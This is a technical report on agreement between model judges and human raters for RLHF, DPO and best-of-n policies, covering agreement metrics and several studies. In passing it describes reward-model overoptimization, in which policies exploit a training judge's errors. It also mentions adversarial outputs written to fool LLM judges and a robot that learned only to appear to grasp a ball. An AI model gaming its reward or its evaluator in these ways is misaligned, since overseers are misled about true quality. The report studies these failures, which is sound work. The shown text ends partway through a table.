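# Agreement between model judges and human raters on RLHF and DPO policies

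## What is being compared, and what counts as agreement?

Developers commonly train a language model first on examples of good answers and then on preferences, which are judgments that one answer to a prompt is better than another. To find out whether the second stage worked, people can compare the new answers with the old ones and pick the better ones, but this is slow and expensive. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and their training set alone took thousands of hours of labelers' time. So a second model often judges the answers instead. Its judgments are useful only to the extent that it picks the answers a person would have picked.

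In this field, *policy* means the language model being trained and compared, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. A *preference-optimized policy* is one trained on pairwise preferences by any of the methods below.

### How a policy learns from preferences

A labeler reads a prompt x and two outputs, and picks the better one. A *reward model* is a language model with an altered last layer, so that it produces a single number r(x, y) for an output y instead of more text. Its training pushes these numbers to predict the labelers' choices. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that a person prefers output a to output b is

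P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead for a predicts that it wins 73% of the time, and a two-point lead 88%. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), averaged over the pairs in which the labeler chose a. Only the difference between two scores on the same prompt enters this loss, so a score has no meaning on its own. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes none of the predictions, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

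*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses the reward model as a source of reward. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not let the policy chase the raw score. They subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

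Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that log-ratio over the trained policy's own outputs is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) of π from π₀, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At 0 nats the two policies are identical. At 3 nats, the trained policy's outputs are, by geometric mean, about 20 times as likely under that policy as under the starting policy, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times as likely.

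Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters for the rest of this report because it implies that a reward model's scores are less reliable on unfamiliar text.

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the same penalized objective, whose best policy has a known form: take π₀, multiply each output's probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that formula around expresses the reward through the policy:

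r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is expensive to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry needs only differences between outputs to the same prompt. So it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with a the chosen output and b the rejected one:

−log σ( β log[π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] − β log[π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)] )

Minimizing the DPO loss makes chosen outputs more likely relative to rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The policy learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no text during this training. β again controls how far the policy moves from π₀.

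*Best-of-n* sampling changes no weights at all. The starting policy writes n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the highest scorer. This still amounts to a new policy, since some outputs now appear more often than π₀ alone would produce them. The usual formula for its divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, log 64 − 63/64 is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The figure grows slowly with n. It is 4.5 nats at 256 samples per prompt, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed 60,000 samples to reach about 10 nats.

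*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always returns the better output, it is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting model, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true value when every output is so improbable that n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. Long free-form answers plausibly meet that condition at moderate n, but one-word answers do not.

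### Why a nat of RLHF is not a nat of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Best-of-n searches near the starting policy, and its KL grows with log n. Each reinforcement learning step starts where the previous one ended, and without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore reaches a much higher KL for the same gain in score. Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same pattern with human raters, who judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be of similar quality at equal average reward, although the PPO policies were farther from the starting policy. Their two final PPO policies had KLs of 14 and 18 nats, compared with 5.2 for best-of-512.

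A more basic problem is that KL also doesn't reliably track changes in a policy's scores or behavior. A policy can drift in a direction unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without changing its scores, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues use KL within one method and set-up, where it gives orderly trends. A claim that a judge stays reliable "up to 5 nats" should name the method, since 5 nats is about as far as best-of-n goes in ordinary use but an early stage of many RLHF runs.

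### Judges, proxies and gold models

A *model judge* is any model that compares or scores outputs in place of a person. The two kinds are reward models and prompted *LLM judges*, which are general-purpose large language models given the outputs and written grading instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats: the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, it scores a single answer, or it grades with a reference solution provided. In the first format, a judge may favor whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. They count every other result as a tie, so the verdicts a study reports depend on the protocol as well as the judge.

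It also matters whether the policy was trained against the judge. The *training judge* is the model judge whose scores the policy learned to raise, and a *held-out judge* is one that took no part in that training. A DPO policy trained directly on human choices has no training judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), however, the DPO loss takes its preferences from a model's verdicts, so that model is the training judge.

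A training judge only approximates human preference, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will exploit its errors. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the training judge's score still rises while true quality falls. To locate that stage, researchers need to measure true quality at many points along many training runs, and human labels for all of them would cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold model*, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. The researchers trained smaller *proxy reward models*, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The proxy is the training judge, and the gold model is a held-out judge for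 the policy, although its labels were used to train the proxy.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explicitly describes the gold model as a replacement for human feedback, and the practice continues. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) average two open reward models to get their gold score and follow reinforcement learning out to 64 nats. (Best-of-n would need around 10²⁸ samples per prompt to get that far; theirs stops at 256 samples and 4.5 nats.) They check the gold score on 444 calibration pairs, using LLM judges from other model families. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports "pairwise agreement" over 5,000 pairs, meaning agreement between the proxy and the gold model. Even a high figure of this kind doesn't show how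 often a person would agree. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses a gold evaluator trained on Reddit votes on stories, and disclaims any "independently established measure of human writing quality."

A gold model is trained on human comparisons of a particular collection of outputs, and any evidence that it can be trusted comes from outputs like those. Overoptimization experiments are most informative at the KL values where proxy and gold scores diverge. There the gold score is typically the only evidence about quality, although this is where the gold model has been checked least. Gao and colleagues explain the proxy's failures partly by the policy's outputs drifting away from the proxy's training data, an explanation that could also apply to a gold model. They list the gap between ground-truth labels and actual human intent as the main limitation of their set-up, and add that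 results may not carry over to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Human raters are therefore needed to test whether each judge keeps agreeing with people as KL grows.

### Measures of agreement

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of output pairs on which judge and human prefer the same output, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calculates as matching verdicts divided by total items. Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two randomly chosen judges agree on a random question. Stiennon and colleagues drop any comparison on which either rater was indifferent, so a judge that guessed at random would score 50%. Keeping ties as a third verdict lowers the score expected by chance, so a study that does this may report a lower figure for the same judge.

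A *win rate*, the share of pairs in which one policy's output beats the other's, is a much weaker thing to match. Suppose a judge and a human each compare policies A and B on the same 100 prompts, and each prefers A 60 times. The win rates are identical. The verdicts need not be, because the two sets of 60 can overlap completely or by as few as 20:

| Both prefer A | Both prefer B | Disagree | Pairwise agreement | Cohen's kappa |
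|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 20% | −0.67 |
| 36 | 16 | 48 | 52% | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

So pairwise agreement can range from 20% to 100%, and a judge that matches the human win rate exactly may still disagree with the human raters on most pairs.

The last column corrects for luck. *Cohen's kappa*, which *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) uses to compare judges with people, is

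κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that two raters with these win rates would reach if their verdicts were unrelated. In the example p_e is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, hence the middle row: 52% agreement is worth nothing there. The correction bites harder when one policy dominates. If a heavily trained policy beats its starting point in 90 pairs out of 100 according to both judge and human, unrelated verdicts would already agree on 82% of pairs. Raw percentages can flatter a judge in real data too, as when *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports human–model agreement as high as 79% alongside kappas of 0.34 to 0.44.

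*Ranking agreement* is how closely the judge's ranking of whole policies matches the human raters' ranking, as measured by a rank correlation. For k policies without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(k(k² − 1)), where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. If the rankings of five policies differ only by a swap of two neighbors, the correlation is 0.9.

A judge and a human can rank two policies the same way while disagreeing on many pairs, and they can also agree on nearly every pair but rank the policies differently. In the first row of the table, they disagree on 80 pairs but both place A above B. If the human instead prefers A on 52 of 100 prompts, and the judge prefers A on 48 of those 52 and B on the rest, they agree on 96% of pairs but rank the policies in opposite order. Even on single items, correlation with human scores is an easier test than kappa. *Judge's Verdict*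 (2025) tested 54 LLM judges, of which 36 correlated with human scores at 0.80 or better, and 27 of those reached its top tier on kappa.

Human raters also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement rate should be reported alongside the rate between humans. The *human ceiling* is the rate at which two human raters agree on the same pairs, around 73% for the labelers of Stiennon and colleagues. The name is a little misleading, since a judge can exceed this rate. Suppose that on every pair each person independently has an 80% chance of siding with the majority view. Two people then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks the majority view agrees with a random person 80% of the time. The ceiling also depends on the raters and the pairs, so a figure from one study does not apply to another with harder comparisons.

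None of these measures shows whether the judgments are correct. Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A model judge that shared the labelers' view of it would have agreed with them perfectly.

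## How often do model judges and people pick the same output?

When comparing summaries or chatbot answers, capable LLM judges typically pick the same output as a person in about two-thirds to four-fifths of pairs. When two people rate the same pairs, they agree about as often. Both rates can change by ten percentage points or more depending on which outputs are compared, who rates them and how agreement is counted, so a rate is hard to interpret without those details.

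### DPO and PPO summaries

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They used GPT-4 to judge their summarization and dialogue results, and ran a human study to check whether it could reasonably replace human raters. They started with GPT-J, a language model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and trained it further with either DPO or PPO. GPT-4 was a held-out judge because it had no part in that training.

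Every comparison used the PPO policy at temperature 0 as the baseline. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at 0 the policy always picks the most probable one. The paper compared this baseline with its best policy (DPO at temperature 0.25), a middling one (SFT at 0.25) and its worst (the same PPO policy at temperature 1). The DPO summarizer was trained with β = 0.5, but the paper reports KL only for a separate task, continuing film reviews, so the KL for summarization is unknown.

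The raters were Stanford students, recent graduates and visitors, most of them computer scientists. Twenty-five people volunteered, but one finished too late to be included. The other 24 judged 25 pairs each, for a total of 600 judgments. The researchers assigned two raters to each DPO pair and each pair involving PPO at temperature 1, but only one to each SFT pair. They told raters to answer "can't tell" only rarely, and dropped the judgments with that answer, about 1% of the total.

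GPT-4 compared the summaries in random order under two prompts. With the *simple* prompt, it had to choose the summary that better covered the most important points. Rafailov and colleagues found that this prompt made GPT-4 favor longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so they also tried a *concise* prompt with an instruction to mark down unimportant or irrelevant details. Under both prompts, GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence comparison followed by "A" or "B" and could not declare a tie.

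| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments, ties removed | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, human raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4–human agreement, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4–human agreement, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
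| Human–human agreement | 65% | not measured | 87% |

GPT-4 agrees with people most often when one policy is clearly worse, and people also agree with each other most often then. A judge could achieve much of this increase without reading the summaries. Raters preferred the baseline in 83% of their judgments on PPO at temperature 1, so a judge that always picked the baseline would have matched them 83% of the time. GPT-4 matched them 85% or 86% of the time. In the SFT comparison, always picking the baseline would have matched raters only 57% of the time, while GPT-4 matched them 77% to 79% of the time.

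Cohen's kappa, calculated from the rounded figures in the table, puts the comparisons in a different order. Under the concise prompt, kappa between GPT-4 and the human raters is about 0.33 for DPO, 0.56 for SFT and 0.40 for PPO at temperature 1. Under the simple prompt, it is about 0.41, 0.51 and 0.45. Agreement beyond chance was therefore highest for SFT. The low figure for DPO may not reflect a weakness in GPT-4, because the DPO policy and the baseline were close in quality and the raters had trouble with those pairs too. Kappa between raters was about 0.28 on the DPO pairs and 0.54 on the PPO pairs. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with a rater at least as well as a second rater did on the DPO pairs, and somewhat less well on the PPO pairs, where the gap in quality was wider.

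These comparisons are imprecise. Only about 125 DPO pairs got two human judgments, because some of the late volunteer's judgments are missing. The 95% interval around the 65% agreement between humans is about 8 points either way, so the differences between 65%, 67% and 70% are well within it. The study supports the claim that GPT-4 agreed with these raters roughly as often as they agreed with each other, but it can't show which agreement rate was higher.

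Under both prompts, GPT-4 gave all three challengers lower win rates than people did, a bias that the agreement rates don't show. The gap was widest for SFT (11 to 16 points). Under the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO, while people preferred DPO. Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones, but its agreement with people on the DPO pairs was no better than the simple prompt's (67% against 70%).

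GPT-4 also judged dialogue, using a third prompt that told it to choose the more helpful response. The human study covered only summaries, so it did not measure how often GPT-4 and people agree with that prompt or on dialogue.

### Newer judges, existing labels

Most recent checks reuse labels from a public preference dataset instead of recruiting raters. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested ten LLM judges this way on 1,000 pairs from each of three test sets. One was TL;DR, the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had labeled. The other two, helpfulness and harmlessness, come from Anthropic's dialogue data, in which each conversation ends with two model-written replies, with the one a person preferred marked.

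Each judge worked in two formats. In the *scoring* format it rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the higher score counted as its preference. In the *choice* format it saw both answers and picked one, then did so again with the order swapped, and the researchers averaged its agreement over the two orders. The results for half of the judges show the pattern:

| Judge | TL;DR: scoring / choice | Helpfulness: scoring / choice | Harmlessness: scoring / choice |
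|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79% / 73% | 74% / 68% | 82% / 60% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 76% / 73% | 74% / 74% | 79% / 56% |
| Qwen2-72B | 75% / 71% | 73% / 71% | 74% / 67% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 76% / 68% | 72% / 69% | 72% / 51% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67% / 66% | 72% / 66% | 62% / 61% |

With 1,000 pairs, an agreement rate near 75% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so most of the large judges are indistinguishable on summaries and helpfulness. A small model can also come close. Qwen2-7B is one point behind the 72-billion-parameter version on helpfulness, though it is 12 points behind on harmlessness.

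He et al. don't report how often people agree with each other on these pairs. The nearest available figure is the agreement of about 72% among Stiennon et al.'s labelers, and several judges exceed it on TL;DR. A judge can do this without superhuman skill. If people agree at that rate, a judge that always picked the output most people prefer could match a single person's label about 83% of the time.

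Model judges agree with people more often in the scoring format than in the choice format in all 28 cases where He and colleagues report both. On harmlessness, GPT-4's agreement is 79% with scoring and 56% with choice. This suggests that models judge better one answer at a time, though part of the gap could come from how agreement was counted. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 often tie, and He and colleagues don't state how they treated ties in this comparison. If they dropped them, the scoring results leave out the pairs the judge found hardest to separate. In the choice format, the judge has to pick every time, and if its pick changes with the order of the answers, averaging gives it half credit. Neither effect is likely to explain a 23-point drop. The harmlessness choice prompt also asked for the *more harmful* reply, which may have confused some models, though the scoring prompt was inverted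 too (10 meant extremely harmful).

These rates are weak evidence of agreement on the policies He and colleagues went on to train. The labeled pairs came from older models used by the datasets' builders, and all ten judges date from 2024 or earlier. He and colleagues evaluated the finished policies with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-5.1, neither of which is among the ten. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, their best method beat its starting policy in 98% of comparisons on TL;DR. No human labels directly test that figure, because they had not checked GPT-4-Turbo against human labels and the outputs it compared were unlike those in the check.

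### How much depends on the task and the rater

A much wider survey shows that applying an agreement rate from one task to another is risky. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels and more than 70,000 items. For the paper's 2025 revision, they tested 11 LLMs on it, giving them the same instructions as the human raters where possible. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categorical labels and Spearman's correlation for graded ratings. GPT-4o, one of the best models, averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50. Its agreement with the human raters ranged from near-perfect on some datasets to slightly worse than chance on others.

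Most of JUDGE-BENCH consists of judgments about single texts, such as whether they are grammatical, toxic or coherent, and Bavaresco and colleagues leave the comparison of paired outputs largely to future work. The part closest to a preference test is LLMBar, which has 419 instructions, each paired with one output that follows it and one that departs from it. LLMBar's two halves use the same task and kind of label and differ only in the bad outputs, which are ordinary failures in the natural half and were written by the dataset's builders to fool LLM judges in the adversarial half. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on the natural half and 0.58 on the adversarial half, while Mixtral-8x7B's fell from 0.54 to 0.06. If the right answer comes first half the time, those kappas correspond to 92% and 79% agreement for GPT-4o, and 77% and 53% for Mixtral.

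The adversarial half is more worrying for optimized policies because training against a judge rewards whatever that judge overrates, even though nobody writes the outputs to deceive it.

Agreement was lowest on safety labels. On DICES, a set of conversations rated for safety, GPT-4o's kappa against crowdworkers was −0.24 on one part and −0.22 on another. Bavaresco and colleagues partly attribute the poor results on safety and toxicity to the models' guardrails. GPT-4 reached 79% agreement when scoring Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, but picking the less harmful of two replies is a different task from deciding whether a single reply is unsafe.

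On graded items, all the models correlated better with non-expert raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria. All the models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which they interpret as a sign that LLMs favor text like their own. The evidence for this interpretation is indirect, because the human-written and machine-generated items mostly come from different datasets and tasks. Still, the lower agreement on machine-generated text is the relevant result for preference-optimized policies, since all their outputs are machine-generated.

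### Why the rates don't compare across studies

| Study | What the judge saw | Human side | Ties | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO, SFT and PPO summaries | one or two volunteers per pair, 593 judgments | dropped, about 1% | 65% on DPO pairs, 87% on PPO at temperature 1 |
| He and colleagues | 1,000 existing pairs per test set | the dataset's own label | treatment of tied scores not stated | none given |
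| Bavaresco and colleagues, LLMBar | 419 pairs, one output right by design | expert label | none, by design | none given |

How ties are counted can change the agreement rate by more than 20 points. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 pairs, gives equal scores on 300, and agrees with people on 525 of the remaining 700. The same verdicts give 75% agreement if ties are dropped, about 67.5% if they are split by coin toss, and 52.5% if they are counted as misses. Ties in the human ratings cause the same problem. Raters told to use "can't tell" rarely, as in the DPO study, make many forced choices between near-identical outputs, and no judge can predict those choices reliably.

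Agreement also depends on whether the judge is compared with one person or a panel. A judge that always picks the output most raters prefer, and matches a single rater 80% of the time, will match the majority vote of three such raters about 90% of the time, because the vote cancels some individual errors. So a study that uses panels will report higher agreement than one that uses single labels, even when the judge and the pairs are the same.

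Using a panel of raters also changes the ceiling. Bavaresco and colleagues estimate theirs by comparing one rater's answers with the combined answer of all the raters, including that one, which gives a higher figure than comparing raters with each other. On QAGS, a set of summaries checked by people for factual consistency, this ceiling is a kappa of 0.74, while Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among the raters, is only 0.49. For Topical Chat, a set of dialogue responses, the two figures are 0.58 and 0.08, so whether people seem to agree broadly or hardly at all about those responses depends on which figure is reported.

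Agreement rates also depend on how a study handles unusable answers. When a model refused to judge or ignored the required format, Bavaresco et al. replaced its answer with one drawn at random from the allowed labels. This keeps the number of items equal across models, but it moves agreement closer to chance for models that often refuse. A study that discards refusals would report a higher rate for the same model, on fewer and probably easier items. He et al. left out Llama-3's harmlessness results because its safety training produced so many invalid judgments.

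### When the check is another model

Many papers that introduce a training method measure agreement between model judges instead of agreement with people. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose a variant of DPO that models preferences one token at a time. They use Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy's answer with the dataset's preferred one on 200 dialogue prompts from Anthropic's data. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the judges are Llama 3 70B and Mixtral-8x22B. Both judges rank the new method above the older ones, and it also wins on a measure that adjusts for answer length. Nguyen and colleagues take the consistent ordering across judges as a sign of genuine improvement "rather than judge bias or verbosity effects."

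The length adjustment guards against one known bias. Using two judges provides weaker evidence, because it can expose only a bias that they don't share. If ties aren't allowed, two judges can both be wrong about the human preference on a pair only when they agree. Suppose each matches people on 75% of pairs, about the rate of the better judges on He and colleagues' test sets. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree with each other on only 62.5% of pairs. If they agree on 90%, they must both be wrong on 20% of all pairs. For judges of this quality, high agreement is therefore evidence of a large shared error.

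90% agreement between two judges guarantees almost no minimum level of agreement with people. The two judges' rates of agreement with people must be within 10 points of each other and average no more than 95%, but they could both be 90% or both be 60%.

Raw agreement between judges is even less informative when one policy nearly always wins. Take 200 pairs on which each of two judges prefers the new policy 183 times:

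| | Judge 2 prefers the new policy | Judge 2 prefers the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 prefers the new policy | 173 | 10 |
| Judge 1 prefers the reference | 10 | 7 |

The judges agree on 180 of the 200 pairs, or 90%. Unrelated verdicts with the same win rates would agree on about 84%, so kappa is only 0.36. If each judge had preferred the new policy on 100 pairs, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Both judges prefer the new policy overall, but kappa is low because they mostly disagree about which pairs it loses. At least one judge prefers the reference on 27 pairs, and both prefer it on only 7 of them.

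Raw agreement is uninformative at the 98% win rate in He and colleagues' summarization results. Any two judges who both report that win rate must agree on at least 96% of pairs, even if their 2% of losses fall on entirely different pairs. Reporting kappa next to raw agreement would at least expose the problem, although with so few losses, a handful of verdicts would change kappa substantially.

The datasets record which answer a person preferred but not how good each answer was, so He and colleagues also compared judges' scores with those from GPT-4, Llama-3.1-405B and a separately trained reward model, using each as a "ground truth" baseline. Qwen2-72B's scores correlated at 0.80 with GPT-4's, 0.79 with Llama's and 0.69 with the reward model's. The other three judges they tested also correlated more strongly with the two prompted LLMs than with the reward model. This may mean that prompted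 LLMs judge alike, or that the reward model is noisier. Without human scores, we can't tell which baseline is closer to human opinion.

Checking a model judge against human raters doesn't take a very large study. Estimating an agreement rate near 75% to within 5 points takes about 290 independent human-labeled pairs, fewer than half the number of judgments Rafailov and colleagues collected from 24 volunteers. Also measuring how often people agree with each other on the same pairs roughly doubles the work.

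## Do model judges and people rank whole policies in the same order?

Model judges and people often rank whole policies in the same order, even when the judges get many single pairs wrong. LLM judges that match about two-thirds of individual human votes have put 20 public chatbots in nearly the same order as the voters. That result depends on the chatbots differing widely in quality and on the judges' errors not favoring any one of them much. These conditions may not hold when researchers compare training methods, because the policies are often close in quality and preference training makes answers longer and more polished, which some judges overrate.

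### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose people prefer policy A to policy B on 60 of 100 prompts. A judge agrees with them on 70% of pairs, and is equally likely to err whichever policy they preferred. It keeps 42 of A's 60 wins and turns 12 of A's 40 losses into wins. The judge therefore gives A a win rate of 54%, which is a smaller lead than people gave it but still puts A ahead of B.

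With even errors like these, a judge with agreement a turns a human win rate w into

0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

At 70% agreement, every lead shrinks to 40% of its true size, so a 60% win rate becomes 54%. With enough pairs, the order of the policies stays the same at any agreement above 50%, but the number of pairs needed rises steeply as the leads shrink. Telling a 60% win rate from an even split at the usual 95% level takes about 92 pairs, while a 54% win rate takes about 600.

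Now suppose people prefer A on only 45 of 100 prompts. The judge counts 20 of A's losses as wins and 10 of A's wins as losses. It still agrees with people on 70 pairs, but it gives A 45 + 20 − 10 = 55 wins, so the order reverses. Collecting more pairs would make the reversed order look more certain without correcting it.

If a model judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, its win rate for a policy can differ from the human win rate by at most 30 points. A policy that people prefer more than 80% of the time will therefore still win more than half of the judge's comparisons, whichever pairs the judge gets wrong, but few comparisons between training methods are that lopsided.

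A biased judge can also rank several policies correctly if its bias is the same for all of them. Suppose each policy is compared with a common baseline, and the judge gets 22% of wins and 36% of losses wrong for every policy, roughly as in the second example. Policies with higher human win rates will then always have higher judge win rates, though the judge may still wrongly place a policy above or below the baseline.

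*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this kind of constancy is enough to identify a ranking when answers can receive only two scores, but not when there are three or more. For example, if one model's answers all deserve a 2 out of 3, and another's deserve a 1 in 55% of cases and a 3 in the rest, their true averages are 2.0 and 1.9. A judge that treats both models identically, scoring the 2s and 3s correctly but giving half of the 1s a 2, raises the second model's average to about 2.18 and ranks it above the first.

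Model judges sometimes rank whole systems in a similar order to people, but not always. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), which used questions on which people mostly agree, even a simple text match ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, though it agreed with people much less on single answers. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, human judgments put the reference systems, called Oracle rankers, above rankers built on language models, but LLM judges put every LLM-based ranker above the Oracle ones.

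### AlpacaFarm's two pipelines

In an early test on preference-optimized policies, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined whether researchers could develop training methods with cheap simulated feedback and reach the same conclusions as with human feedback.

AlpacaFarm simulated a crowd of raters with 13 annotators, each combining an OpenAI model with its own prompt format, examples and batch size. For the training data, it also flipped 25% of the verdicts at random, because without such variability the simulator failed to reproduce the overoptimization seen with human feedback. It did not add this noise when evaluating policies.

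Every method started from SFT 10k, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. In one pipeline, simulated annotators provided the training preferences and evaluated the resulting policies, while in the other, crowdworkers did both. A policy's score was its win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

| System | Win rate, simulated pipeline | Win rate, human pipeline |
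|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k (more example answers) | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on preferred outputs) | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

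Across eleven systems, Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the simulated evaluators' ranking and the human ranking. On single pairs of responses, the simulated evaluators matched the majority vote of three people only 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

The correlation is partly due to easy cases, such as GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA model, which are so far apart that almost any judge would order them correctly. Without the four models that Dubois and colleagues didn't train themselves, the correlation is 0.94. The four systems in the table that learned from preferences in both pipelines (PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and Binary FeedME) finished in the same order in both. This is encouraging, though four systems have only 24 possible orders. DPO tied with PPO in simulation but has no human result. By the usual formula, best-of-1024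 has a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats from its starting policy, so the agreement for that method is a low-KL result.

A larger problem is that the two pipelines trained different policies. The correlation therefore shows that *methods* rank alike, which was the purpose of the test, but not that people and the simulated judge would rank the same policies alike. Dubois and colleagues did, however, ask people to rate the best PPO policy trained on simulated feedback. It beat Davinci003 43% of the time, compared with 44% for SFT 10k, so people saw no improvement over SFT 10k, although PPO led it by 10 points in the simulator.

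### Twenty public models and nine DPO policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its human labels come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers took 16,038 votes on 20 leading models, favoring models already trained with some form of RLHF. They measured how often each judge matched a vote, excluding votes for a tie, and how closely its ranking of the 20 models matched the voters'.

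| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Spearman correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Athene-RM-70B (a reward model) | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, Arena-Hard prompt | 65.7% | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 0.85 |
| Starling-RM-34B (a reward model) | 62.9% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 001, Arena-Hard prompt | 62.6% | 0.94 |

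Pairwise agreement predicts ranking agreement poorly here. The older Gemini model matched fewer human votes than Claude did with the AlpacaEval prompt, yet its ranking of the models was much closer to the human ranking. Changing only Claude's grading prompt moved its pairwise agreement by 2 points and its rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.97. A plausible explanation is that one prompt led to errors that favored particular models.

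Frick and colleagues then tested which of these measurements predicts whether a reward model will train a good policy. They selected nine popular, high-scoring reward models. For each of 8,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers, and each reward model scored all of them. Each reward model's highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and another of the 16, picked at random, became the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produced nine policies that differed only in which reward model had scored the answers.

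The researchers put the policies and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. Arena scores come from a Bradley–Terry fit, and each has a 95% interval of about ±10 points.

| Reward model used for DPO | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
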